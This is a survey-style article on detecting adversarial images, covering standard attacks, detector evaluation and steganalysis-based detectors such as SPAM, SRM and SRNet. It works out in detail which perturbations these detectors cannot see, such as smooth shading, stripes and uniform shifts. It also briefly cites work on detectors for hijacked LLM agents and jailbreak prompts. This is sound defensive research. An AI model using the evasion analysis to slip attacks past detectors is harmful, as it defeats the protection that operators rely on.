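# Adversarial Example Detection and the Range of Perturbations It Covers

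## What adversarial images and their detectors are, and what coverage means

An adversarial image is a picture that somebody has altered so that an image classifier mislabels it, although a person would still give it the original label. An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that takes the numbers that make up a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (Akhtar, Mian and colleagues, 2021) dates the discovery to 2013, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues added imperceptible noise to a photograph of a dog and a well-known network labelled it an ostrich.

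Much of the later work tries to build classifiers that resist such changes, whereas detection leaves the classifier unchanged and adds a separate test. A detector computes a score for each incoming image and flags the image as adversarial when the score passes a threshold. Each kind of detector measures a particular trace of tampering, so it may miss alterations that leave a different trace. A detector's coverage is the range of alterations it catches.

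### Measuring a change to an image

A greyscale image is a grid of brightness values, normally whole numbers from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and a colour image is three such grids. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) write the classifier as a function that turns these values into a list of probabilities, one per class. The label is the class with the highest probability. If x is the original image and x′ the altered one, the perturbation is δ = x′ − x. An attack is targeted if the attacker chooses one wrong label in advance, and untargeted if any wrong label will do.

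The definition also needs the person. Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems*, treat the human viewer as a second classifier: the machine's answer changes between x and x′, the human's answer does not, and the two images lie close together as the human perceives them. Nobody has an exact formula for that last distance, so researchers substitute a norm, a numerical measure of how much the pixels changed. Three are in common use:

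- L0 counts the pixels that changed.
- L2 is ordinary Euclidean distance: square each pixel's change, add up the squares and take the root.
- L∞ (L-infinity) is the largest change to any single pixel.

As an example, we alter a nine-pixel patch from a nearly even grey area in three ways. The patch's original rows are 120 122 121, 119 121 123 and 118 120 122.

| Alteration | Patch afterwards, row by row | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
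|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add and subtract 2 in a chequered pattern | 122 120 123 / 117 123 121 / 120 118 124 | 9 | 6 | 2 |
| Add 2 everywhere | 122 124 123 / 121 123 125 / 120 122 124 | 9 | 6 | 2 |
| Add 6 to the centre pixel | 120 122 121 / 119 127 123 / 118 120 122 | 1 | 6 | 6 |

The first two alterations are the same size under all three norms, but their patterns are very different. The chequered one widens the gap between the first two pixels of the middle row from 2 to 6, while the even one leaves every gap between neighbours unchanged. A detector that works from differences between neighbouring pixels therefore has a change to measure only in the chequered case, and no bound stated as a norm will separate the two. Carlini and Wagner say that no such metric matches human perception perfectly.

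Papers also scale pixel values differently. Some keep them between 0 and 255 and others divide them by 255, so an L∞ bound of 8 in one paper equals a bound of 8/255, or about 0.031, in another.

### The standard attacks and the other classes of perturbation

Changes of a few grey levels can overturn a classification. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explain this as the sum of many small effects. Suppose a unit in the network computes a weighted sum of n pixel values. An attacker who moves every pixel by a small amount ε, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative, raises the sum by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. The perturbation's L∞ norm stays at ε however large the image is, but the effect on the sum grows with n. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so with ε at 0.007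 (on a scale from 0 to 1) and m at 0.01, the sum rises by about 10.5.

Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) applies this to a whole network. It computes the gradient of the classifier's error to find which direction of change in each pixel increases the error. It then moves every pixel by ε in that direction, in one step: x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient). With ε at 0.25 on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, one of their networks mislabelled 89.4% of the altered images.

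The basic iterative method (BIM), also called the iterative gradient sign method (IGSM), repeats the FGSM step in small increments. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) changed each pixel by one grey level per step and clipped the result after every step to keep each pixel within ε of its original value. Their rule gives 20 steps for ε = 16. They found that BIM produces much finer perturbations than FGSM and confuses the classifier more often.

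Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes the same steps but starts from a random point within the bound, and often runs again from other random points. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started it from 100,000 random points around each of five images and found that the runs ended at very similar levels of error. This led them to conjecture that no other attack that uses only gradients would do much better within the same bound. PGD has since become the standard benchmark attack, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025).

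Two other attacks set no bound beforehand and look for the smallest change that works. DeepFool (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) builds on the fact that the shortest path across a linear classifier's boundary is perpendicular to it. For a neural network, the algorithm approximates the curved boundary as flat, steps to it, and repeats until the label changes, with a final overshoot of 2%. Its perturbations were on average about a fifth the size of FGSM's.

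The Carlini–Wagner attack minimises the sum of two terms, the size of the perturbation and a penalty that is positive until the target class has the highest score. A coefficient c sets their balance, and the attack finds a suitable c by binary search, as *Feature Squeezing* (2017) describes. The attack has versions for the L0, L2 and L∞ norms. A confidence setting makes it continue until the target class leads by a chosen margin, which requires a larger perturbation.

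These five attacks appear as test cases in most of the literature on detection. Apart from the L0 version of Carlini–Wagner, they are free to change every pixel separately, and nothing in them keeps the changes to neighbouring pixels alike. The perturbations they produce tend to resemble faint noise. Other classes do not:

- Sparse changes alter a handful of pixels by large amounts. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) ranks pixels by their influence on the output and changes the top few; the one-pixel attack changes one.
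- Patches put a conspicuous pattern in one part of the picture, for instance as a printed sticker.
- Smooth changes vary little from one pixel to the next, like faint shading.
- Colour changes shift hues or tones by a rule that applies across the image.
- Geometric warps rotate, slide or bend the picture.
- Generated images come whole from a generative model, so there may be no original to subtract.

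Attacks in the last three classes are often unrestricted, meaning they may change pixel values by large amounts as long as the picture still looks natural or keeps its meaning. For example, shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel can produce a large L∞ distance along every sharp edge, but the photograph still looks natural to a viewer. However, Akhtar and colleagues report that an overwhelming majority of additive perturbations in the literature are norm-bounded. Mądry and colleagues, who worked with L∞, named broader notions of similarity as a direction for future research.

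### Scoring a detector

Two rates describe a detector at a given threshold. The true-positive rate is the fraction of adversarial test images it flags, and the false-positive rate is the fraction of ordinary test images it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

The defender can set the threshold without any adversarial images. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) describes the usual method, in which the defender scores a held-out set of clean images, chooses a tolerable false-positive rate such as 2%, and sets the threshold at the score that only 2% of those images exceed. The rate holds for new images only to the extent that they resemble the held-out ones. *PASA* (2024), which sets thresholds for 1%, 5% and 10% on validation images, notes that a detector is highly unlikely to show the same rate on test images, and so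 measures the rate again on the test images.

Papers often summarise a detector's performance across all thresholds with the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, abbreviated AUROC or AUC. The curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, interpret the area as the probability that an adversarial image scores higher than a clean one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

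Detectors with the same area under the curve can perform very differently at low false-positive rates. One detector might catch 80% of adversarial images with no false positives, after which its curve rises in a straight line to 100% caught at a false-positive rate of 100%. Another's curve might rise in a straight line from zero to 100% caught at a false-positive rate of 20%. Both have an area of 0.90, but at a false-positive rate of 1%, the first catches about 80% of adversarial images and the second 5%. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) therefore calls it critical to also evaluate detectors at fixed false-positive rates. It reports that on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, accuracy on clean images fell from 92.49% to 88.70% with the detector set to a 5% false-positive rate.

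Whether 5% is tolerable depends on how rare attacks are. Suppose a service receives a million images, of which 100 are adversarial, and runs a detector with a true-positive rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 5%. The detector catches 95 of the 100 but also flags 5% of the 999,900 ordinary images, producing 49,995 false alarms. Only about one alarm in 527 is real. For half the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to drop to roughly one in ten thousand.

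Stefan Axelsson made this argument about computer intrusion detection in 2000. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) finds that the field still widely overlooks it. According to the paper, most machine-learning systems in the field raise false alarms on about one harmless event in a hundred, and a rare few do so on one in a thousand. Even the lower rate would produce a thousand false alarms alongside the 95 real detections in the example above.

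Outside image classification, *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested detectors for language-model agents that an attacker has taken over. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879, but when 2% of cases were attacks and the threshold was set to catch 80% of them, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. Its precision also fell from 0.117 when the harmless cases were plainly harmless to 0.039 when they were chosen to be confusing.

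### Coverage as a table

A true-positive rate is always measured against a particular attack. Coverage is therefore best thought of as a table of true-positive rates, with a row for each class of perturbation and a column for each detector, all measured at the same false-positive rate. A detector covers a class when its true-positive rate for that class is high enough to be useful. A rate close to the false-positive rate is useless, because flagging images at random would do as well.

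Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021) published something close to such a table in *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*. They tested eight detectors under the same conditions on four image datasets and counted only attacks that had fooled the classifier. Four of the eight appear below. Feature squeezing filters the image and compares the classifier's output before and after. The NSS (natural scene statistics) detector learns from PGD images how tampering disturbs the statistics of pixel values. MagNet measures how badly a network trained on clean images reproduces the input, and NIC compares activity inside the classifier with patterns from clean images. All figures are the percentage of adversarial CIFAR-10 images that each detector flagged.

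| Attack | Feature squeezing | NSS | MagNet | NIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, L∞ bound 16 | 35.34 | 99.94 | 3.11 | 58.48 |
| FGSM, L∞ bound 32 | 32.83 | 99.67 | 100.0 | 87.32 |
| PGD, L∞ bound 16 | 0.2 | 93.24 | 0.66 | 100 |
| PGD, L2 bound 0.25 | 73.59 | 7.38 | 0.55 | 72.18 |
| Carlini–Wagner, L∞ | 56.18 | 27.48 | 13.23 | 61.68 |
| DeepFool | 39.18 | 50.15 | 57.33 | 84.91 |
| JSMA (sparse) | 78.18 | 47.11 | 0.5 | 51.64 |
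| Rotation and translation | 22.46 | 31.73 | 2.32 | 48.77 |
| Average of 18 attacks | 43.9 | 47.93 | 10.11 | 78.65 |
| False-positive rate | 5.07 | 6.56 | 0.77 | 10.08 |

Feature squeezing and NSS differ sharply in the two PGD rows, although their average detection rates are only four points apart. NSS flags 93% of the L∞ images but hardly more of the L2 images than of clean ones. Feature squeezing does well on the L2 images but flags only 0.2% of the L∞ images, far below its rate on clean ones. Aldahdooh and colleagues attribute that failure to filters designed only for small distortions. MagNet's detection rate rises from 3% to 100% when the FGSM bound doubles.

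The average also depends on which attacks were included. Thirteen of the 18 are versions of FGSM, BIM or PGD, and rotation is not included. An attacker can choose whichever attack the detector catches least often. On MNIST, the NSS detector had an average detection rate of 77.21% with no false positives, but it caught only 0.01% of JSMA images.

This table is an incomplete measure of coverage. Its columns use different false-positive rates, so NIC's higher entries come partly from a looser threshold. It also has no rows for smooth changes, colour changes, patches or generated images, because the study didn't include them. These gaps are easier to overlook than low entries because they don't lower any average.

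Coverage is also a concern in research on text. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) tests whether detectors of jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a language model's safeguards, cover each known family of prompts consistently at false-positive rates of 5% and 1%.

### What the attacker knows

Each cell also depends on an assumption about the attacker. An oblivious attacker attacks the classifier without taking the detector into account. A detector-aware attacker designs the image to pass the detector as well, typically by adding the detector's score to the quantity the attack minimises. Aldahdooh and colleagues distinguish a middle case, in which the attacker knows the type of detector but has no access to its internals or training data and must estimate how it behaves.

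*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a checklist for testing defences, asks evaluators to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, but many have not. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2021) reports that the vast majority of the detector papers it examined show that a detector catches some fixed attacks and then conclude that it withstands all attacks. *GraphRectify* (2026) notes that attacks that take the detector into account can often bypass detectors that had looked reliable.

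Tests with oblivious attackers are still informative, though more so when the detector fails. An image that it misses in such a test would also get past it if a more knowledgeable attacker submitted it. A successful detection shows only that the detector works on images made in the same way, and this limit applies to all the rates in the CIFAR-10 table.

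## Detectors that compare neighbouring pixels

Most surfaces in a photograph are wider than one pixel, so a pixel usually has nearly the same value as its neighbours. An attack that changes every pixel separately weakens this regularity, and a detector can measure this change without consulting the classifier. Gao (2021), in *Detecting adversarial examples by additional evidence from noise domain*, observed that adversarial images have a clearly larger total variation than their originals, meaning larger differences between adjacent pixels.

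The methods for comparing neighbouring pixels come from steganalysis, the detection of messages hidden in images. In least significant bit (LSB) matching, for example, a steganographer compares the last binary digit of a pixel's value with the next digit of the message and, where they differ, adds or subtracts 1 at random. The change is invisible, but it is made without regard to the neighbouring pixels. *Steganalysis by Subtractive Pixel Adjacency Matrix* (Pevný, Bas and Fridrich, 2010) treats the hidden message as a weak signal added independently to the pixels, which also fairly describes the perturbation that FGSM or PGD adds to an image. *Detection based Defense against Adversarial Examples from the Steganalysis Point of View* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) starts from an earlier remark by Goodfellow and colleagues that adversarial examples are "a sort of accidental steganography".

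In *Detecting Adversarial Examples*, Schöttle, Schlögl and colleagues (2018) compared steganalysis with image forensics, the study of forged pictures. They chose steganalysis because adversarial attacks alter individual pixels, whereas a forger often alters large connected parts of a picture. This suited the standard attacks, but the borrowed tools were not made to detect changes to large areas.

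Schöttle and colleagues also noted that a steganographer tries to make altered images statistically indistinguishable from ordinary ones, whereas an ordinary adversarial attacker only wants to push the image into another class. A larger bound ε lets the attacker push it further, but the larger change also makes the image more abnormal. They therefore expected detection to work best against the attacks that are hardest for a classifier to withstand.

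### Predicting a pixel from its eight neighbours

Their detector uses one of the earliest and simplest methods in steganalysis. It predicts each pixel's value from its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/2 for each of the four that share a side with it and −1/4 for each of the four diagonal ones. The weights add to 1, so the prediction is exact in a flat area. The residual is the pixel's actual value minus the predicted value.

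In the nearly even nine-pixel patch from the previous section, the centre's four side neighbours add up to 484 and its diagonal neighbours to 481, so the filter predicts 484/2 − 481/4 = 121.75 for the centre. The actual value is 121, so the residual is −0.75. After the chequered alteration of 2 grey levels, the prediction is 115.75 and the actual value is 123, so the residual rises to 7.25. The alteration that adds 2 everywhere leaves the residual at −0.75.

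The detector condenses all the residuals into one score:

score = (1/n) · Σ wᵢ · (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)

Here n is the number of pixels, xᵢ is the value of pixel i and x̂ᵢ is its prediction. The weight wᵢ is proportional to 1/(5 + σᵢ²), where σᵢ² is the variance of the pixels around pixel i. Neighbours predict a pixel badly in textured areas, so residuals there get less weight. A residual in a perfectly flat area counts 21 times as much as one where the variance is 100.

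### Which patterns leave a residual

Subtracting the prediction from the pixel is the same as applying a 3×3 filter with the rows 1/4 −1/2 1/4, −1/2 1 −1/2 and 1/4 −1/2 1/4. The second difference of three consecutive values a, b and c is a − 2b + c, which is zero when b is halfway between a and c. The filter takes second differences horizontally, takes second differences of the results vertically, and divides by 4.

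The calculation is linear, so the residual of an altered image equals the residual of the original plus the residual of the perturbation. It is therefore enough to run the perturbation through the filter by itself. Any perturbation is a sum of waves, each with a horizontal frequency ωx and a vertical frequency ωy. In radians per pixel, a frequency of 0 means no variation and π means a reversal at every pixel. A second difference multiplies a wave of frequency ω by −4·sin²(ω/2). Doing this in both directions and dividing by 4 gives the filter's response:

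response = 4 · sin²(ωx/2) · sin²(ωy/2)

A chequered pattern of size ε has frequency π in both directions, so both sines equal 1 and the pattern raises or lowers every pixel's residual by 4ε. This is why 2 grey levels moved the residual in the example by 8. For a product of two waves that each repeat every 32 pixels, sin²(π/32) is about 0.0096 and the response is about 0.00037. An attacker could give this product an amplitude of 50 grey levels without changing any residual by more than 0.02 of a level before rounding.

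| Perturbation | Change in the residuals |
|---|---|
| Chequered pattern of ±ε | 4ε up or down at every pixel |
| Each pixel moved by +ε or −ε at random | 1.5ε (root mean square) |
| One pixel raised by ε | ε at that pixel, −ε/2 at its side neighbours, ε/4 at its diagonal ones |
| Product of two 32-pixel waves with amplitude A | at most 0.00037A |
| The same amount added everywhere | 0 |
| Linear ramp from dark to light | 0 |
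| Vertical or horizontal stripes, however sharp | 0 |

Stripes don't change the residual, even though they aren't smooth. A vertical stripe doesn't vary from top to bottom, so its vertical second difference and the product are both zero. The same holds for any perturbation that consists of one amount per column plus one amount per row. If an attacker brightens a rectangle by ε, the residual changes only at sixteen pixels around the corners, by ε/4 each, whether the rectangle is ten pixels wide or two hundred.

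Images store whole grey levels, however, so a smooth perturbation becomes a series of one-level steps, which leave slight residuals where they cut diagonally across the pixel grid. Pixels already at 0 or 255 also can't go past those limits, which breaks up an otherwise uniform shift.

The response describes individual residuals, but the published score is a signed average of them. In a chequered pattern, residuals of +4ε and −4ε alternate and would cancel if the average weighted all pixels equally. With equal weights, the residuals of any perturbation would almost cancel over the whole image, because the filter's coefficients sum to zero. Any signal in the score must therefore come from the unequal pixel weights and the image borders. The response formula shows which patterns give the detector no signal, but it can't predict detection rates for the others, which have to be measured in experiments.

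### The test on handwritten digits

Schöttle and colleagues tried the detector on MNIST with two classifiers that Mądry and colleagues had published. One had ordinary training and the other had adversarial training, in which the network also learns from adversarial images with their correct labels. They attacked both with PGD, using full knowledge of the classifier but not accounting for the detector. They set the detection threshold at the highest score among 50,000 clean training images, and the detector raised no false alarms in any test.

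| PGD bound ε (scale 0 to 1) | Same bound in grey levels | True-positive rate, ordinary classifier | True-positive rate, adversarially trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 13 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 0.10 | 26 | 0.529 | 0.000 |
| 0.15 | 38 | 0.982 | 0.001 |
| 0.20 | 51 | 1.000 | 0.009 |
| 0.30 | 77 | 1.000 | 0.047 |
| 0.37 | 94 | 1.000 | 0.574 |
| 0.40 | 102 | 1.000 | 0.848 |

The perturbations the detector catches are very large compared with those used in attacks on photographs, which often stay within 8 grey levels. It catches none at 13 levels. This is partly because its threshold is strict, and a defender who tolerated some false alarms would catch more.

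With perturbations bounded at 0.3 in both cases, the detector flagged every image made against the ordinary classifier but fewer than one in twenty made against the adversarially trained one. Schöttle and colleagues found that in the second group the attack had changed more pixels in a homogeneous way, which kept them closer to the values the filter predicted. Adversarial training had made the noisier perturbations ineffective, and those that still worked happened to be more even, so PGD mostly evaded the detector without being designed to.

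Schöttle and colleagues combined the two defences by sending only unflagged images to the classifier, and counted a flagged attack as a success for the defence. Against PGD with ε up to 0.5, overall accuracy never fell below 96% with the adversarially trained network and stayed above 50% with the ordinary one. Accuracy stayed high with the adversarially trained network because the detector began to work at about the ε where that network began to fail. The researchers wrote that their method could not reliably detect adversarial examples that alter large connected parts of an image, and suggested looking to methods that find copied and pasted regions in forged pictures.

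### SPAM: how one difference follows another

A single average discards most of the information in the residuals. Later steganalysis methods count how often particular combinations of values occur and train a classifier on those counts. SPAM, the subtractive pixel adjacency matrix of Pevný and colleagues, counts combinations of simple differences between neighbouring pixels.

If a row of pixels has the values 120, 121, 122, 123, subtracting each pixel from the one to its left gives the differences −1, −1, −1. Raising the second pixel by 2 changes the row to 120, 123, 122, 123 and the differences to −3, 1, −1. Changing one pixel shifts two consecutive differences in opposite directions, so an attack that alters pixels separately makes rises followed by falls, and falls followed by rises, more common. SPAM measures how common each sequence of consecutive differences is.

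The version that Liu and colleagues used works as follows:

1. Compute the differences between neighbours in eight directions: left, right, up, down and the four diagonals.
2. Keep only differences from −3 to 3, which leaves out sharp edges.
3. For each direction, estimate the probability of each difference given the two before it. This is a second-order Markov chain, and with seven possible values it has 7³ = 343 probabilities.
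4. Average the four horizontal and vertical tables into one and the four diagonal tables into another, which gives 2 × 343 = 686 features.
5. Train a classifier on the features of clean and adversarial images.

For the last step, Liu and colleagues used an ensemble of Fisher linear discriminants, simple linear classifiers that each work on a random subset of the features.

Since SPAM uses first differences, it responds to stripes that the 3×3 filter cancels. A uniform shift leaves these differences unchanged. A wave that repeats every 32 pixels with an amplitude of 8 grey levels changes the difference between neighbours by at most about 1.6 levels, while a chequered pattern with an amplitude of 2 changes it by 4. An attack that remaps colours can also alter these differences, because a steep tone curve enlarges them.

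### The Spatial Rich Model and the weighting of likely pixels

The Spatial Rich Model (SRM), which Jessica Fridrich and Jan Kodovský published in 2012, uses many kinds of residual instead of a single kind of difference. Some of its 45 predictors are linear, like the 3×3 filter or the rule that a pixel equals its right-hand neighbour. The others compute up to five linear residuals at the same pixel and keep the smallest or the largest. If the horizontal difference is 2 and the vertical one is −5, the "min" residual is −5 and the "max" residual is 2.

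SRM then rounds each residual to a coarse scale and limits it to the range −T to T. It counts how often each combination of four adjacent rounded residuals occurs, horizontally and vertically. With T = 2, each residual has five possible values, so there are 5⁴ = 625 possible combinations. The counts for all predictors and several rounding scales make up 34,671 features.

Each predictor uses only a pixel's immediate neighbours, so together the predictors cover more patterns than one filter does, but still only over short distances. A uniform shift raises a pixel and its prediction by the same amount, so the difference between them stays the same however many of these predictors are used.

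SPAM and SRM treat all parts of a picture alike, although attacks tend to concentrate on the pixels that most influence the classifier. Liu and colleagues therefore estimated a modification probability for each pixel. They picked 100 wrong classes at random, computed how strongly each pixel would influence an attack towards each class, scaled the results between 0 and 1 and averaged them. For the Carlini–Wagner attack, they instead ran the attack and used the sizes of the actual changes. Enhanced SPAM multiplies each sequence by the probabilities of the pixels involved. Enhanced SRM adds the highest probability in the group of four to its count, instead of adding 1.

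The detector has to compute the map from the image it receives, which may already be adversarial, but Liu and colleagues found that an image and its adversarial version produce quite similar maps. Unlike pixel statistics alone, the weighting requires the classifier's gradients and a good deal of extra computation for every image.

### The test on photographs

Liu and colleagues took 40,000 images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes, and attacked VGG-16, a standard image classifier from 2014. They used 25,000 for training, 5,000 for validation and 10,000 for testing. Each cell below shows the percentage of adversarial images flagged, then the percentage of clean images wrongly flagged.

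| Attack | SPAM | Enhanced SPAM | SRM | Enhanced SRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, bound of 2 grey levels | 94.3 / 5.1 | 97.0 / 2.8 | 97.9 / 2.4 | 98.1 / 1.9 |
| BIM, bound of 2 grey levels | 94.1 / 6.0 | 96.4 / 2.9 | 97.0 / 3.3 | 97.2 / 2.9 |
| DeepFool | 84.8 / 14.5 | 86.3 / 11.3 | 94.9 / 5.6 | 95.3 / 5.0 |
| Carlini–Wagner, L2 | 67.8 / 30.4 | 83.0 / 19.8 | 90.9 / 11.9 | 93.4 / 7.7 |

These results against FGSM and BIM are much better than those of the 3×3 filter on digits, even though the perturbations here are less than a tenth as large. SPAM does poorly against Carlini–Wagner, detecting 68% of adversarial images but also flagging 30% of clean images at the same threshold. Enhanced SRM does much better, but the service in the previous section, with 100 attacks in a million images, would still get about 77,000 false alarms for 93 detections.

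Liu and colleagues trained a separate detector for each attack and tested it only on that attack. They proposed that a defender who doesn't know the attack could run a series of detectors, one for each common attack. They didn't measure how such a series would perform, and each added detector brings its own false alarms. The table shows that each of these attacks changes pixel statistics in a way that a classifier can learn to detect.

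The method also needs large images. Liu and colleagues reported that it could not do very well on MNIST or CIFAR-10 because the images are too small. Second-order SPAM estimates 343 probabilities from runs of four consecutive pixels. A 28 by 28 digit contains only 700 such runs in the horizontal direction, while a 224 by 224 photograph contains 49,504. SRM has 34,671 features and needs even more data.

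### Perturbations too small for pixel statistics

These detectors can miss noise that is faint or sparse. *Adversarial Examples Detection Beyond Image Space* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tested SRM against three attacks that alter an image very little. DDN (decoupled direction and norm) controls the perturbation's size separately from its direction and shrinks the perturbation whenever the image already fools the classifier. EAD (elastic-net attack) adds a penalty on the sum of absolute changes, which leaves many pixels untouched. SparseFool looks for a small set of pixels to change.

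The results below are accuracies, the percentage of clean and adversarial images that each detector sorted correctly. Guessing gives 50% when there are equal numbers of each. Chen and colleagues proposed the PACA detector as a remedy. The classifier was ResNet-34 for ImageNet and VGG-16 for Caltech-256, a collection of about 30,000 pictures.

| Attack | SRM, ImageNet | PACA, ImageNet | SRM, Caltech-256 | PACA, Caltech-256 |
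|---|---|---|---|---|
| SparseFool | 53.4 | 98.3 | 82.8 | 97.2 |
| EAD | 74.8 | 89.2 | 83.5 | 90.7 |
| DDN | 65.6 | 91.5 | 78.1 | 97.3 |
| Carlini–Wagner, L2 | 87.2 | 96.1 | 97.6 | 98.0 |
| PGD, bound of 0.03 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 99.8 | 99.3 |

On ImageNet, SRM detects PGD almost perfectly but does barely better than guessing against SparseFool. This may be because SRM counts groups of residuals over the whole picture, and a few altered pixels among 50,000 hardly change the totals. This weakness is unrelated to smoothness, so a defender could fix it and still have no protection against gradual shading.

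PACA, short for pixel artifacts and confidence artifacts, adds information from the classifier. Chen and colleagues noticed that an attack that stops as soon as the label flips leaves the classifier with similar confidence in its top two classes. A stronger attack such as PGD makes the classifier confident in the wrong class, but it has to change the pixels more. The detector therefore has two streams. One is a neural network that examines the image. Following a design from steganalysis, its early layers avoid averaging adjacent pixels, since that would remove the faint noise the network is meant to detect.

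The other stream computes −log p, where p is the probability the classifier assigns to the class it chose. This value is 0.01 when p is 0.99 and 0.67 when p is 0.51. The stream then calculates how sensitive the value is to each pixel and feeds the resulting map into a second network of the same design. PACA adds the scores of the two networks.

Removing one stream at a time shows that each matters most for a different attack. Without the image stream, accuracy on ImageNet stays at 91.1% for DDN but drops from 96.1% to 68.5% for Carlini–Wagner. Without the confidence stream, it stays at 92.2% for Carlini–Wagner but drops to 76.2% for DDN. The improvement on DDN therefore comes almost entirely from the confidence stream.

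The design assumes that an attacker must choose between low classifier confidence and conspicuous noise. An attacker might avoid this choice by using a smooth perturbation, which can make the classifier confident without disturbing the differences between neighbouring pixels. Chen and colleagues did not include such an attack.

### SRNet, a steganalysis network

Steganalysts have largely moved from hand-made features to neural networks that learn their filters from data. SRNet (2018) is the best known of these networks, and *Defining Cost Function of Steganography with Large Language Models* (2025) still describes it as a widely adopted baseline. Bonnet, Furon and Bas applied it to adversarial images in *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses* (2020). They considered the earlier tests dated, calling VGG-16 deprecated and SPAM and SRM outdated.

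The experiments used 18,000 ImageNet images of 224 by 224 pixels and attacked EfficientNet-b0, a more recent classifier. Each attack searched for the smallest perturbation that fooled the classifier, in at most 200 steps. All images had whole pixel values, as real image files do. The detectors were trained on FGSM images alone, and every threshold was set for a 5% false-positive rate. The table gives the percentage of adversarial images flagged and the perturbation sizes, measured as average L2 distances in grey levels.

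| Attack | Average size | SRM (brightness only) | SRM for colour | SRNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 286 | 72.0 | 83.3 | 93.5 |
| PGD, L2 version | 84 | 65.0 | 81.2 | 93.3 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 97 | 68.8 | 83.6 | 94.5 |
| DDN | 186 | 79.5 | 91.9 | 94.8 |

An L2 distance of 84 over 150,528 pixel values is a root-mean-square change of about 0.2 grey levels, and SRNet still detected 93% of these images. PGD fooled the classifier on 88% of the pictures, but fooled both the classifier and SRNet on 5.9%. SRNet was not trained on any PGD, Carlini–Wagner or DDN images.

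The figures for SRM are well below those of Liu and colleagues, and Bonnet and colleagues said they could not reproduce the earlier results. They suggested that their own attacks were finer or that rounding to whole values made a difference. The perturbation sizes support the first explanation. With a bound of 2 grey levels, FGSM moves nearly every pixel value by 2, which at this image size gives an L2 distance of about 776. The FGSM perturbations of Bonnet and colleagues averaged 286, so a detection rate for FGSM is hard to interpret without the size of the perturbation.

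The two studies from 2020 and 2021 also differ on whether such detectors work on attacks they weren't trained on. When Chen and colleagues trained SRM on one attack and tested it on another, many of the accuracies were around 50%. Bonnet and colleagues found little loss, but their attacks were more alike. Each stopped at the smallest perturbation it could find, while Chen and colleagues mixed sparse, minimal and fixed-size attacks. The DDN images that Bonnet and colleagues used also had more than twice the average distortion of their PGD images, so the 94.8% result for DDN doesn't show whether SRNet would detect the attack at its smallest.

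Bonnet and colleagues also found that attacks on a more robust classifier were larger but harder to detect, as in the test of the 3×3 filter on handwritten digits. When they repeated the PGD attack on an adversarially trained version of EfficientNet, the average perturbation grew from 84 to 112, but SRNet's detection rate fell from 93.3% to 87.5%. These detectors also had more difficulty with perturbations shaped by steganographic costs, which steer changes towards pixels where they are hard to detect.

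### Newer tests

*Robust Adversarial Example Detection Algorithm Based on High-Level Feature Differences* retested the enhanced rich model in 2025 on ImageNet images with the classifier ResNet-50, and the model again did well. It correctly labelled between 98.2% and 99.9% of images as adversarial or clean for BIM, two variants of BIM called MI-FGSM and SINI-FGSM, and AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks. All four attacks are norm-bounded, and the bounds tested were 4, 8 and 16 grey levels. The model was trained on 5,000 image pairs, but the paper does not make clear which attack produced them.

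The same study then altered the pictures slightly before attacking them. JPEG compression, frost effects and changes of contrast made little difference, but faint random noise, with a standard deviation of about 5 grey levels, reduced accuracy from 98% to between 50% and 51%. Independent noise of this strength leaves residuals of about 7.7 grey levels in the 3×3 filter, more than a random change of ±4 levels does, so the detector may have been unable to tell a noisy photograph from an attacked one. A detector that gives every image the same answer scores 50%, so the accuracy alone doesn't show whether this one flagged everything or nothing. Both outcomes are bad for a defender, because photographs taken in poor light often contain noise.

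*Tackle CSM in JPEG Steganalysis with Data Adaptation* (2026) still uses the 3×3 filter of Schöttle and colleagues, with the signs reversed and under the name KB filter, to remove a picture's content. The residual reflects how the camera or editing software processed the image. Noise is independent from pixel to pixel as recorded by the sensor, but later processing correlates neighbouring values. Clean images from different sources therefore have different residuals, and a threshold set on one source may give a different false-positive rate on another.

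*FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also uses local differences but with far fewer features. It describes an image with 51 statistics, 39 of which come from brightness gradients, which measure how steeply and in which direction values change around each pixel. Nine describe spatial frequencies, as in Fourier detectors, and the rest cover edges, texture and the distance from a set of normal images. A small classifier uses these statistics to decide whether the image is adversarial. When trained and tested on the same attack, it was between 97.8% and 99.9% accurate for FGSM, PGD, Carlini–Wagner and DAmageNet, a published set of adversarial photographs.

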